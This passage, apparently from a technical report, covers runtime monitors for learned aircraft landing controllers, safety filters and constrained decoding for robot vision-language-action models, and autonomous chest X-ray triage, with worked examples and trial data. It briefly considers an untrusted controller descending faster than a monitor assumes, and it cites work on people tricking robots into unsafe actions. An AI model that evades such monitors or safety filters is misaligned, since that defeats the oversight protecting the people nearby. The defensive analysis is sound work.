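This calculation assumes that the learned controller keeps descending at 4 m/s during the delay, but an untrusted controller might descend faster. If it can immediately steepen the descent to 6 m/s, the loss is 18 + 18 = 36 metres, and the process has to start at 46 metres or higher. A fixed cap on the rate of descent would therefore let the learned controller keep control for longer, as would a faster monitor. If the monitor takes one more second to compare several images, it may raise fewer false alarms, but the aircraft can lose another 6 metres. Starting the switch higher up leaves more room for such delays but aborts more landings that would have ended normally.

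### When the measurements are the same

The monitor also has to work from what the sensors report. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an aircraft approaching a runway with vehicles on the ground. The safety rule sets a minimum distance between the aircraft and the vehicles, but the monitor receives only their perceived positions. It has to estimate the probability that the aircraft will break the rule, and to raise an alarm if that probability is too high.

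Their monitor uses a model learned from simulated runs. The model's probabilities are uncertain, so the monitor stores each one as a range and calculates the risk from the worst values. For instance, if the chance that a van enters the runway lies between 1 and 5 per cent, the monitor uses 5 per cent. With an alarm threshold of 3 per cent, the aircraft would abort the landing even if the true chance were 1 per cent. The method protects against underestimating the risk as long as the true values lie within the ranges. It estimates only the probability of breaking the rule, though Skurka and colleagues note that they could extend it to include the impact of breaking it.

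Even a cautious monitor is limited by what its sensors measure. Al-Eryani's main result, from October 2026, concerns learned controllers for mobile phone networks, where an attacker may control some of the devices that send measurements. The proof constructs two sequences of events, one safe and one unsafe, that produce exactly the same measurements, so a monitor can't tell them apart. If it switches, it interrupts safe operation, and if it doesn't, it misses a danger. Any switching rule must therefore give up either safety or availability in such a case, regardless of its computing power or training data.

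Al-Eryani also works out when this problem disappears. If an attacker can control *q* measurements, the measurements left after removing any 2*q* must still settle the safety question. This condition is necessary and, when the measurements have no noise, sufficient. For example, if one of an aircraft's altimeters may be false (*q* = 1), two altimeters that read 20 and 60 metres leave both heights possible. If a third also reads 60, the true height must be 60, because only one reading can be false. Three altimeters are enough because one is left after removing any two.

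The monitor can meet this condition without knowing the exact state. If the switch must happen by 46 metres, a monitor that can't distinguish 60 metres from 80 can still make the right choice. Sensors that an attacker can't influence help even more. In Al-Eryani's test network, with three trusted measurements, the system could tolerate six corrupted ones instead of two, because the trusted three were enough to determine the state.

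Where the condition fails, the safest monitor switches whenever any state consistent with the measurements is dangerous. It won't miss a danger, but an attacker who can bring the system close to the boundary can trigger the switch at will.

The same argument applies without an attacker. If thick fog turns the camera image uniformly white, the image is the same whether the runway is empty or has a lorry on it. No monitor that uses only that image can distinguish the two cases. A radar might, so adding a different sensor can do more than improving the monitor.

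### What EASA asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets out its expectations for learned components in a concept paper on machine learning. According to Christensen and colleagues, the published version, Issue 02, asks developers to

- follow a "W-shaped" process, which adds steps for training the model and verifying the learning process to the usual V-shaped sequence of design followed by testing
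- give measurable bounds on how well the model will perform on new data
- verify the model against its requirements
- show that it behaves stably and robustly throughout its operational design domain, including at the edges and in unusual combinations of conditions.

Statistical tests alone do not satisfy these objectives, because no finite set of tests can cover a large input space. In August 2026, EASA was still consulting on a proposed Issue 03, which widens the scope from machine learning to AI in general and renumbers the objectives, so the details may change.

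Older aviation standards also apply. They expect developers to settle requirements and complete documents phase by phase, which fits poorly with repeated training on new data. Christensen and colleagues report that developers have reconciled the two for a few applications, such as recognising runway signs, up to assurance level C on a scale from E (failure has no effect on safety) to A (failure could be catastrophic). Above C, the usual verification methods are not enough for learned components.

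The safety net directly addresses these demands because developers can check every grid point against the table. A landing network has no such list of inputs, so its developers have to estimate its performance on new images from a sample. Images of one runway resemble each other so closely that Dario and colleagues kept all images of each runway in the same part of the data. If each of their 79 test runways counts as one independent trial, a network with no failures on any of them could still fail at up to 3.7 per cent of similar runways, at 95 per cent confidence. The network they tested was wrong on a fifth of the images.

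## Robots controlled by vision-language-action models: filtering each motion command

Engineers can write a formula for how fast a robot's hand may approach a surface, although nobody can write one for tidying a kitchen safely. They can therefore leave the tidying to a learned model and check each motion command against the speed formula before sending it to the motors.

### From an instruction to a motor command

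A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the bowl on top of the cabinet" and outputs motion commands. Separate parts of the network turn the images and the words into arrays of numbers, a third part combines them, and the last part, the action decoder, turns the result into a command. In *VLSA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a common command format of seven numbers: the hand's speed in three directions, its rotation about three axes, and a signal that opens or closes the gripper. On their laboratory robot, the model runs 15 times a second, and a conventional controller running 1,000 times a second makes the joints follow the model's commands.

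An engineer who programs a factory arm specifies where it moves and when it grips, so anyone can list its motions in advance and fence off the space they cover. A VLA determines its own motions. Told to move a bowl, it determines which object is the bowl, where to grip it, which way to carry it and when to let go. It also takes a wider range of inputs. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* that conventional robots typically take structured goals and sensor readings, while robots built on these models may also act on free-form language and on text they find in the scene.

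Images don't contain all the information that matters. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI* that an image can show an object's shape but leave its mass, friction or contact with the gripper uncertain.

### The control barrier function

A control barrier function is a formula *h* that describes how far the robot is from danger. It takes the robot's state *x* (its position, for example) and gives a number that is zero or more in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The filter lets *h* fall only at a limited rate:

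d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*k* · *h*(*x*).

The designer chooses the gain *k*, which must be positive. The condition allows *h* to fall quickly when it is large, but not to fall at all when it reaches 0. If the robot starts in a safe state and the condition always holds, *h* never drops below its starting value times *e*^(−*kt*), which is always positive, so the robot stays safe.

The model's command *u*_VLA may break this condition. The filter therefore solves a small optimisation problem in every control cycle:

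choose *u* to minimise ‖*u* − *u*_VLA‖², subject to d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*k* · *h*(*x*).

This gives the permitted command nearest to the one the model requested. If the request already meets the condition, it passes through unchanged.

Suppose a hand is 0.15 m from a surface and has to stay at least 0.05 m away. Let *h* be the distance minus the margin, so *h* = 0.10 m. If the hand approaches at speed *v*, *h* falls at the rate *v*. With a gain of 2 per second, the condition becomes

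*v* ≤ 2 × 0.10 = 0.2 m/s.

If the model's command is 0.5 m/s forwards, the filter cuts the speed to 0.2 m/s. When the hand is 0.10 m from the surface, the limit is 0.1 m/s, and it keeps shrinking as the hand gets closer. Sideways motion doesn't change *h*, so if the command also includes 0.3 m/s sideways, the filter leaves that part unchanged, whereas an emergency stop would cancel both motions.

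The gain determines how late the filter acts. At 10 per second, the value Hu and colleagues use, the filter would not reduce a request for 0.5 m/s until *h* fell to 0.05 m. To follow the limit from there, the arm must slow at 5 m/s². An arm that can manage only 2 m/s² needs about 6 cm to stop, so it would go about 1 cm into the margin. A lower gain avoids this but slows the robot whenever it works near anything.

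The calculation also needs the correct distance. If the cameras put the surface 7 cm too far away, the filter will let the hand move past the surface's true position while *h* is still positive.

### Collisions in 1,600 simulated runs

Hu and colleagues built a filter of this kind, called AEGIS, that works with existing VLAs without retraining. A separate vision-language model, which doesn't control the robot, takes the instruction and an image of the scene and identifies the single object most likely to get in the way. An object detector finds that object in the image, and depth measurements give its position in 3D. AEGIS then fits the smallest ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) that encloses the measured points, puts another ellipsoid around the robot's hand, and uses the distance between them as *h*.

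They tested it in simulation on 16 household tasks with added obstacles. In half of the scenarios the obstacle stood near the target object, and in the other half it blocked the hand's path. With 50 runs of each scenario, there were 1,600 runs for each method. The underlying model was π0.5, a VLA adapted to these tasks. The results with the full range of hand movements were:

| Task group | No collision: π0.5 alone | No collision: with AEGIS | Task completed: π0.5 alone | Task completed: with AEGIS |
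|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 14.0% | 68.0% | 59.3% | 68.5% |
| Goal | 20.0% | 76.5% | 60.0% | 82.8% |
| Object | 18.0% | 71.3% | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Long | 16.5% | 59.8% | 54.3% | 46.3% |
| Average | 17.1% | 68.9% | 57.8% | 67.5% |

Collisions fell from about 83 per cent of runs to 31 per cent. Task success rose in most groups because π0.5 had been knocking over obstacles that then hid the object it needed, but it fell by 8 percentage points on the long tasks. Hu and colleagues observed that avoiding an obstacle could take the arm into positions that were rare in the training data, such as unusually high above the table, where the model behaved erratically. When they let the hand move but not rotate, collisions with AEGIS fell to 22.1 per cent of runs, and success on the long tasks rose.

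Runs continued after a collision, so some of the completed tasks included one. From the averages, we can tell only that between 36 and 67.5 per cent of runs finished the task without hitting anything. The high collision rate of π0.5 is partly due to where the testers put the obstacles, so it doesn't measure how often the model would hit things on an ordinary table. Hu and colleagues also ran two tasks on a real arm, where π0.5 hit the obstacles and the filtered version avoided them, but they give no success rates.

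The optimisation adds 0.356 milliseconds to a control cycle of about 19 milliseconds, not counting the time taken by the vision-language model that identifies the obstacle. The VLA takes about 17 milliseconds of the cycle, so a second large model could hardly fit in the remaining time and must run less often than once per cycle. The filter may therefore not keep the robot away from an object that someone puts down after the last check.

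### What the proof covers

Hu and colleagues prove that the hand will never hit the obstacle if the system has picked the right obstacle, measured it accurately and enclosed both it and the hand completely. The hand still hit obstacles in simulation, and they attribute the remaining collisions mainly to violations of these assumptions. Sometimes the vision-language model named the wrong object, or the detector put the object in the wrong place. To remove stray measurements, AEGIS discards the 20% of points farthest from the centre, which can cut off a real part of the obstacle. The proof covers only the hand, so the robot's elbow or forearm can still hit something.

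As with Mobileye's safe-distance formula, the mathematics holds for the scene as perceived. *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases* (2025) describes another safety layer for robot models that similarly requires a known state, a known model of how commands move the robot, and constraints written as explicit formulas. The motion model is usually available because the robot's ordinary controller already requires one, but accurate constraint formulas for a cluttered kitchen are much harder to get.

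### Constraining the model while it generates actions

A filter changes a command after the model has produced it. *SafeDec* (Kapoor, Ganlath and colleagues, 2025) instead applies the constraint while the model is choosing the command. Its experiments use robots that search simulated homes for objects, not robot arms. The models that control these robots choose from a short list of actions, such as moving forward or turning, and give each a probability.

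An engineer writes a rule in signal temporal logic, a notation for conditions that must hold over time. A rule can require the robot to stay out of certain areas, to stay out of one area until it has visited another, or never to return to an area it has left. For each possible action, a simple model of motion predicts where the robot would end up. The hard version of SafeDec then sets the probability of any action that would break the rule to zero. If the vision-language-action model gives 70 per cent to moving forward, 20 to turning left and 10 to turning right, and moving forward would enter a forbidden area, the remaining probabilities become 67 per cent left and 33 per cent right. The soft version favours actions that stay well within the rule, but leaves every action possible.

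Kapoor and colleagues tested three navigation models with three rules, using 200 runs for each combination. They also tested a filter that replaces a forbidden action with a default one, such as turning on the spot, much like switching to a backup controller in an aircraft. The ranges across the nine combinations were:

| Method | Runs that kept the rule | Task success compared with no constraint |
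|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 71–84% | – |
| Default action | 100% | 3.5 to 14 points lower |
| Hard version | 100% | 1 to 10 points lower |
| Soft version | 83–96% | 6.5 points lower to 1 point higher |

The hard version completed more tasks than the default action in all nine combinations, by 0.5 to 5 points. Each difference is small enough to be chance, but all nine are in the same direction, which suggests that keeping the model's own ranking of the permitted actions has a real but modest benefit.

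The hard version also has a guarantee, which holds if the robot knows its own position accurately, moves as the motion model predicts, and has a rule that describes the real danger. In one test, the team added random errors of about 1 cm and 1 degree to each predicted step, and the robots broke the rules only slightly more often. The soft version has no guarantee, because the robot can still choose a forbidden action, but the robot is less likely to get stuck when a small error in the motion model makes a safe action look unsafe.

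### Training safety into the model

In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) put the constraint into training instead. They trained a robot in simulated homes with five kinds of hazard, including narrow corners, closely packed fragile objects, a knife balanced on an edge and an active stove. Training maximises task success while keeping the average number of violations per run below a limit, and it penalises violations more heavily whenever the average is above that limit.

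The safety-trained model had much lower costs than FLaRe, a similar model trained only for task performance. On tasks that required finding and picking up an object, the average cost fell from 43.4 to 8.1, while task success rose slightly, from 60.5 to 63.7 per cent. In extreme situations, including some where the robot may be unable to complete the task, *SafeVLA* reports a cost of 2.2, compared with 71.7 for FLaRe.

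This is good evidence of safer behaviour, but it doesn't guarantee that any single run will be safe. If the permitted average were one violation per run, 99 clean runs and one run with 100 violations would meet the limit. Nothing checks the commands after training. The cost also barely reflects severity, since a bump in a corner counts as much as knocking a knife off a table.

Kapoor and colleagues combined the two methods on tasks with fragile and dangerous objects. Without the hard constraint, SafeVLA had a cost of 0.205, about the same as FLaRe's 0.192, so its advantage did not appear on this narrower test. Adding the constraint cut the cost to 0.015 for the safety-trained SafeVLA, but only to 0.115 for FLaRe. SafeVLA's task success fell from 86.5 to 82 per cent. Neither cost reached zero, probably because the written rules missed some of what the cost measures.

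*ShieldVLA* (2026) similarly argues that training with penalties often leaves some violations or makes the robot too cautious. It trains a second network to estimate from camera images which states are recoverable. Near the edge of the recoverable region, training rewards only recovery, so the model can't trade safety for task success there. Across five benchmarks, this cut the safety cost by 57 per cent on average compared with SafeVLA. But the boundary is learned, so there is still no proof that the robot stays inside it.

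### Harm without a collision

A geometric filter works with distances, but many household injuries have little to do with distance. A cup of boiling water and a cup of cold water have the same shape, so they have the same *h*. If a robot carries the boiling water over a child's arm at a permitted distance, the filter does not intervene.

AEGIS can change the hand's speed and rotation, but the distance between the two ellipsoids doesn't depend on how far the gripper is open. If the model closes the gripper too hard on a wine glass, or opens it above someone's foot, *h* stays the same and the command passes. The ellipsoid around the hand also has a fixed size and reaches at most 12 cm from its centre, so the blade of a long kitchen knife in the gripper could stick out of it.

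The robot can also do the wrong task with movements that are geometrically safe. If a person asks for water, the robot might pick up a bottle of bleach and hand it over smoothly, without hitting anything. A filter could block this only if another part of the system identified the bottle and recognised why it was the wrong one.

The robot has to touch things to do its job, so designers also can't solve the problem by treating everything as an obstacle. AEGIS therefore needs a vision-language model to separate the obstacle from the target, which makes the proof depend on a learned component.

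Some researchers also use such models to check meaning. *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (2026) describes a system that selects constraints to suit the task and surroundings, checks the plan against them and replans if necessary. A constraint such as "keep hot liquids away from people" could cover the cup, provided the system recognises that the liquid is hot. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) contrasts fast geometric filters with slower checks of meaning, and describes lightweight semantic constraints as a possible compromise. In *Beyond alignment* (2026), Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues argue for several layers of context-aware guardrails, because people can trick these robots into unsafe actions.

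Stopping can cause harm too, depending on what the robot is doing at the time, as with robotaxis that stop in traffic. If an emergency stop cuts the power to a gripper that needs power to hold on, the robot drops its load. An object that falls 1 metre lands at 4.4 m/s, 22 times the speed the filter allowed in the earlier example. A gripper that stays closed by spring force avoids this, but it may keep hold of a trapped finger.

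### Limiting the force of a contact

Robots that work beside people will sometimes touch them, so the industrial standards also limit the force of that contact. ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, had a major overhaul in 2025 (The Robot Report, *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul*, 2025). According to Humanoid Liability's *ISO 25785 humanoid safety standards*, the second part of ISO 10218 now includes ISO/TS 15066, an earlier specification that set force and pressure limits for robots working with people.

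A force limit implies a speed limit. As a rough model, treat the contact as a spring of stiffness *s*. The spring absorbs the energy of the approach, so ½*mv*² = *F*²/(2*s*), and the peak force is

*F* = *v* √(*ms*).

Here *v* is the speed at contact, and *m* combines the moving mass of the robot, *m*₁, with that of the body part it hits, *m*₂, as *m*₁*m*₂/(*m*₁ + *m*₂). Suppose both masses are 8 kg, which makes *m* 4 kg, and the stiffness is 22,500 N/m. The peak force is then 300 newtons for each metre per second of speed. A contact at 0.5 m/s gives 150 newtons, and one at 0.2 m/s gives 60. If the limit for that part of the body were 60 newtons, the robot could move no faster than 0.2 m/s near it. (These values are invented to show the calculation and are not limits from the standard.)

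If the person's arm is pinned against a table and can't recoil, *m* becomes the robot's full 8 kg and the force at 0.2 m/s rises to about 85 newtons. If the robot is carrying a 4 kg load, the force on a free arm rises to about 66 newtons, just over the limit. On a production line, the engineer knows what the robot will carry, but a robot controlled by a VLA may pick up a closed container whose weight the cameras can't show. The robot therefore has to measure the load or assume a heavy one.

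Pressure needs a limit separate from force because the same force does more damage over a smaller area. A force of 60 newtons produces a pressure of 10 N/cm² when spread over 6 cm² of padding, but 1,200 N/cm² at a screwdriver tip of 0.05 cm². The VLA chooses what the robot holds, and that choice affects the severity of a contact as much as speed does.

Limits on force, pressure and speed bound the severity of physical contact even if the model has completely misunderstood the task, but they don't limit the harm from hazards such as boiling water or bleach.

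### When a humanoid loses power

A robot arm bolted to the floor generally stays in place if its motors stop and its brakes engage. A humanoid has to keep adjusting its joints to stay upright, so cutting the power can make it fall.

If a humanoid 1.7 metres tall and weighing 60 kg topples about its feet like a uniform rod, the fall releases about 500 joules and the head reaches the floor at about 7 m/s. In the contact example, the robot's 8 kg of moving mass had 0.16 joules of kinetic energy at 0.2 m/s. Stopping the robot to prevent a light touch could therefore make it fall, causing an impact with about 3,000 times as much energy. The rod takes less than a second to go from a 5-degree lean to a 30-degree lean, which leaves little time to react.

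A better fallback would be to stop the task but keep the balance controller running until the robot has knelt or sat down. The robot can discard the VLA's commands immediately, as long as the sensors, motors and software that maintain balance still work. Keeping them working is a fail-operational requirement, which is harder to meet than a requirement to cut the power. Keeping people out of reach of a fall also limits the harm, but a robot meant to hand things to people has to work close to them.

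Existing standards fit these machines poorly. The engineering body IEEE (2025) found that most robot standards assume a machine that is fixed in place or stays upright without active control. BSI, the British standards body, lists the gaps for a balancing robot in a factory: ISO 10218 does not address the risks of moving around, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, and the standard for personal care robots does not cover industrial sites.

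ISO 25785-1, which ISO lists as a committee draft under review, is meant to fill this gap. It covers industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced, whether they have legs or wheels. A second part will cover how companies integrate these robots into a workplace. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the work, writes in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that the project began in July 2025 and has a three-year timeline, which would mean completion around mid-2028. DIN, the German standards body, lists a parallel European project that began in January 2026.

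The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. It does not cover homes, where a robot is more likely to encounter children or boiling water.

In August 2026, China's industry ministry proposed at least 100 key standards for humanoids by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026) reports that in December the ministry opened a week-long consultation on plans for mandatory national standards, including ones for mechanical and electrical safety. Another planned standard, on ethical design, responds to the spread of humanoids into home care and childcare, and would require a robot to get the user's confirmation before intimate physical contact. The consultation was about whether to start writing these standards, so they did not yet limit what robots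 could do.

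## Chest X-ray reading without a radiologist: narrowing which cases the system decides

Software that reads chest X-rays can leave a film to a person, whereas a robot has to send its motors a command many times a second, however unfamiliar the scene. ChestLink, a product of the Lithuanian company Oxipit, reports a film on its own only when it classifies the film as normal with high confidence, and a radiologist reads the rest.

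Under this restriction, the software never reports disease on its own, so it can't diagnose a healthy person with a tumour. The remaining error is clearing a film that shows something abnormal, and the restriction doesn't limit how serious that abnormality can be.

### Threshold, coverage and error rate

Machine-learning researchers call this approach selective prediction. The network gives each film an abnormality score, and the designer chooses a threshold. The software clears films that score below the threshold and passes the others on. Coverage is the share of films that it clears. The error rate that matters for safety is the share of cleared films that are abnormal.

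Both depend on the patients as well as the software. If π is the share of films that are abnormal, then

coverage = π × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − π) × specificity

error rate = π × (1 − sensitivity) / coverage.

Sensitivity is the share of abnormal films that the software passes on, and specificity is the share of normal films that it clears.

Suppose a hospital takes 1,000 films, of which 720 are abnormal. At 99 per cent sensitivity, the software wrongly clears about 7 of the abnormal films. At 50 per cent specificity, it also clears 140 of the 280 normal ones. It therefore clears 147 films without a radiologist, and about 5 per cent of those reports are wrong. If a screening clinic uses the same software and only 100 of its 1,000 films are abnormal, the software clears 450 normal films and 1 abnormal one. The share of films it clears triples to 45 per cent, and the error rate among them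 falls to 0.2 per cent.

The hospital example resembles a 2023 Danish study that tested ChestLink on 1,529 patients. Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports* gives ChestLink's sensitivity as 99.1 per cent, compared with 72.3 per cent for the radiologists' reports. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChestLink cleared 120 normal films and 10 abnormal ones, so almost 8 per cent of its clearances were wrong. The review also says that ChestLink sorted 28 per cent of films without a radiologist, but that figure counts only normal films, and the share of all films is 8.5 per cent.

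### The Danish threshold study

*Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2024) then examined where to set the threshold. The researchers ran a commercial tool on consecutive films from 1,961 adults, taken at four Danish hospitals in January 2020. AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?* reports that the tool can detect up to 124 findings, of which its developer considers 39 unremarkable. The vendor rescaled the scores for the other 85 and used the highest as the score for the whole film, so a single suspicious finding could send the film to a radiologist.

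Two chest radiologists, who did not see the tool's output, labelled 1,231 films as remarkable and 730 as unremarkable. The specificities in Gotkine (2024) imply these results:

| Sensitivity of at least | Normal films cleared | Abnormal films cleared, at most | Coverage | Error rate, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 179 | 1 | 9% | 0.6% |
| 99.0% | 344 | 12 | 18% | 3.4% |
| 98.0% | 385 | 24 | 21% | 5.9% |

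Loosening the threshold from 99 to 98 per cent clears another 41 normal films and about 12 abnormal ones. Nearly a quarter of these additional clearances are wrong, although the overall error rate stays below 6 per cent.

Plesner concluded that the tool could have reported more than 20 per cent of the films with fewer clinically relevant errors than current practice. But the team set the thresholds on the same films it used to measure performance, so the tool may do worse on new patients. Even without that problem, one miss in 1,231 abnormal films is compatible with a true sensitivity of 99.6 per cent, which would mean about five misses in that many films. Plesner also wanted a trial on new patients before widespread use.

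### How radiologists grade a miss

Waymo can grade a crash by the injuries it caused. Radiologists usually have to grade a missed finding before anyone knows what happened to the patient, so they ask what a doctor would have done about it. RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024), from the Radiological Society of North America, gives the Danish definitions:

- Clinically insignificant: the radiologist would mention the finding but expect no action.
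- Clinically significant: the radiologist would mention it and expect some clinical action.
- Critical: the radiologist would call the referring doctor immediately, check whether a clinician had already acted on the finding, or explicitly recommend follow-up imaging.

One chest radiologist graded every miss, with access to the patient's earlier X-rays but without knowing whether the software or the original report had missed the finding. For this comparison, the team set the software's threshold so that it missed exactly as many abnormal films as the reports did, 158 of the 1,231:

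| Grade | Missed by the software | Missed by the reports |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 27 (2.2%) | 14 (1.1%) |
| Clinically significant | 51 (4.1%) | 44 (3.6%) |
| Clinically insignificant | 80 (6.5%) | 100 (8.1%) |

The totals are equal, but the software had almost twice as many critical misses. HCPLive reports a P value of 0.01 for that difference, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference in clinically significant misses is small enough that it could be due to chance.

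Plesner attributes this to radiologists interpreting a film in light of the patient's situation, which the software doesn't do. A radiologist may leave out a harmless old scar on purpose, and the study would count this as a miss. The software therefore has to be more sensitive than the radiologist to do no more harm. If the same share of its misses were critical at 98 per cent sensitivity, about 4 of its 24 misses would be critical, compared with 14 critical misses in the reports.

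For some patients, the choice of threshold would have mattered. A 67-year-old woman had a tumour that looked like a harmless thickening of the lung lining, which the original radiologist reported and sent her for a CT scan to check. The software would have cleared her film at the 98 per cent threshold but passed it on at 99 per cent. A 30-year-old woman's enlarged lymph nodes were missing from the original report, but the software flagged her film at every threshold.

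One person graded all the misses, so the study can't show how often another radiologist would have agreed. Blinding prevents the grader from favouring one side, but it doesn't correct for an unusually strict or lenient idea of "critical".

Radiologists also disagree about which films are normal. Oxipit describes a Finnish test of ChestLink on 9,579 primary-care films, of which 4,451 were normal according to the original reports and 4,644 according to a later consensus reading. At least 193 films therefore changed category. The error the test was meant to measure was much smaller, since ChestLink's reported sensitivity of 99.8 per cent corresponds to only about 10 missed films.

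### Larger trials since 2024

Newer studies are much larger, and two of the largest assessed films as they came in. In *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026) ran a silent trial at five hospital sites in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). For 12 months, software from another company, Annalise, scored 63,083 films in the background while radiologists reported them as usual.

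*Autonomous artificial intelligence for sorting results of preventive radiological examinations* (Vasilev, Sychev and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of three products on 575,549 screening films in Moscow. AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* describes a third set of results, from ChestLink on British films.

| Trial | Films the software called normal | Clinically significant misses | Misses per 10,000 cleared |
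|---|---|---|---|
| Annalise, NHS | 12,422 | 31 | 25 |
| ChestLink, UK | 9,821 | 15 | 15 |
| Three products, Moscow | 315,491 | 290 | 9 |

The NHS and Moscow trials both report clinically significant misses in 0.05 per cent of all films, including those the software left to a radiologist. Among only the films the software would have cleared, the rate is 0.25 per cent for the NHS and 0.09 per cent for Moscow. Because the Moscow patients came for routine screening and the trials graded misses differently, the gap doesn't prove that the Moscow products are better.

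The NHS figure may also be too low. Experts reviewed only the cases where the software and the radiologist's report disagreed, so they would not have seen an abnormality that both had missed. The Danish study contains one such case, a faint rib fracture that the report missed and the software missed at every threshold.

Moscow's reported sensitivity of 99.9 per cent is less reliable than its count of misses. The table in Vasilev and colleagues' review lists no false alarms among the 260,058 films the products flagged. That is implausible for software tuned to catch everything, so the table probably counts every flagged film as abnormal. The review cites a range of 1 to 20 per cent for the share of chest films that are abnormal. If the true share in Moscow was 5 per cent, the 290 misses would imply a sensitivity of 99.0 per cent.

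Serious misses appear to be rare in these trials, at roughly one to three per 1,000 cleared films, but more common than early claims suggested. In 2022, Oxipit said that ChestLink had processed more than 500,000 films at pilot sites with no clinically relevant errors, according to AuntMinnie's *Oxipit secures CE Mark for autonomous imaging AI*. The later British test found 15 such errors in fewer than 10,000 clearances. The trials counted the misses that would have occurred if nobody had read the cleared films, but they can't show how many patients would have come to harm before someone noticed a miss.

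### What the software missed in Moscow

In *Errors in automated triage of preventive chest scans* (Bazhin, Vasilev and Vladzymyrskyy, 2025), the Moscow team re-examined its errors and graded each miss with a fixed list. A collapsed lung, a nodule or fluid around the lung was always significant, while a healed fracture, a calcified spot or an enlarged heart never was. The fixed list makes the grading consistent but ignores each patient's circumstances. An enlarged heart can be an important clue in someone who is short of breath, and a nodule that doctors already know about may need no new action. Of the 78 missed nodules, 14 were visible in the patients' earlier images and had already been described.

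Some of the misses were not subtle. A 28-year-old man with a fever, a cough and crackling sounds in his right lung had a shadow 103 millimetres across on his film, but the software found nothing. In 9 other cases, the software correctly marked an area of inflamed or fluid-filled lung on a first film but missed what remained of it on a follow-up.

Such areas accounted for 188 of the 290 significant misses. In 161 of the 188, the patients' records described symptoms of an acute respiratory illness and typical lung sounds. The team argues that these patients should have been sent for a diagnostic examination instead of routine screening. Excluding them from automated sorting would have removed more than half of the significant misses without changing the software, but this rule would depend on the referring doctor recording the symptoms.

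The team also tried having a second AI product read each film. This cut misses by only 31.6 per cent, leaving about two-thirds of them. Both products read the same image without the patient's history, so common-cause failures are likely. The measured reduction doesn't support the expectation, in Vasilev and colleagues' review, that double reading will completely eliminate clinically significant errors. Adding a second product also lowers coverage, because a film that either product flags goes to a radiologist.

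### When the same score means a different risk

A confidence score is reliable only for patients and equipment like those on which developers tested it. Suppose that at the screening clinic, where 10 per cent of films are abnormal, 1 in 500 films scoring just below the threshold is abnormal. The hospital, where 72 per cent are abnormal, adopts the same threshold. If normal and abnormal films look the same in both places, the odds that a film with any given score is abnormal rise by a factor of

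(0.72 / 0.28) / (0.10 / 0.90) ≈ 23.

About 1 in 23 films with that score is now abnormal. This change does not show up in the scores, because each film gets the same score as before. A monitor for unfamiliar images, like the one on the landing camera, would also miss it, because each film looks ordinary.

A monitor has a better chance of detecting new equipment, because it changes the image itself. A machine that produces less contrast could make small nodules harder to see and lower their scores, so the software would clear more films that contain them. An unexplained rise in coverage would be a simple warning sign.

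Local training can make a large difference. SimonMed (2026), a US imaging company, tuned a report-writing model, already trained on more than 5 million chest X-rays, on 150,000 films from its own outpatients. The model's sensitivity to lung nodules rose from 62.6 to 80.8 per cent, with a modest loss of specificity. These are the company's own figures, and the model is still investigational. Oxipit starts each ChestLink installation by running the software on the customer's past films. This can reveal whether the software suits those films poorly at the start, but it can't detect a change two years later.

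Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* that autonomy removes the usual way of finding errors, which is to compare the software's result with a radiologist's report. They suggest that radiologists read a random sample of the cleared films. The sample would have to be large. Radiologists checking 5 per cent of the NHS trial's 12,422 clearances would have found, on average, 1.6 significant misses in the year, or 3.1 if the miss rate had doubled, and chance could easily hide that difference.

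### Delays, shortages and objections

The main argument for autonomous reporting is that patients already wait too long. Nash and colleagues put the UK's shortfall of radiologists at 30 per cent, projected to reach 40 per cent by 2028, and estimate that 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report. A tumour on a film that goes unread for five weeks is in effect missed for that time. Software can clear a normal film within minutes and leave radiologists more time for the others.

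Vasilev and colleagues report that sorting cut costs in Moscow by 43.7 per cent. A hospital with sicker patients would save less, because the software could clear fewer films. Normal films are also probably the quickest to read, so clearing 20 per cent of films may save less than 20 per cent of a radiologist's time.

Some objections concern the purpose of a report. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal. The software could classify that X-ray correctly, and the patient could still come to harm if the doctor stopped investigating because of the result. There is also no agreed definition of "normal" for elderly patients or people recovering from surgery.

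Radiologists' work may also suffer. If they see only difficult films, they may tire faster and lose their sense of what a normal chest looks like, and trainees would have fewer normal films to learn from. Hospitals could address this by leaving some normal films on their reading lists, though the system would then decide fewer cases. Liability for a miss is less clear. Current instructions usually hold the healthcare professional responsible, which makes little sense when no professional has seen the film. In a survey that Nash and colleagues cite, 80 per cent of respondents supported AI in radiology, but only 5 per cent supported autonomous AI.

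*Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage* describes a compromise that a clinic in Singapore has used since January 2025. Doctors there can act on a film that the software classifies as normal before a radiologist has read it, and the radiologist's report follows by the next day. Radiologists save no reading time, but patients get an answer sooner, and a wrong clearance should stand for only about a day.

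### What regulators permit

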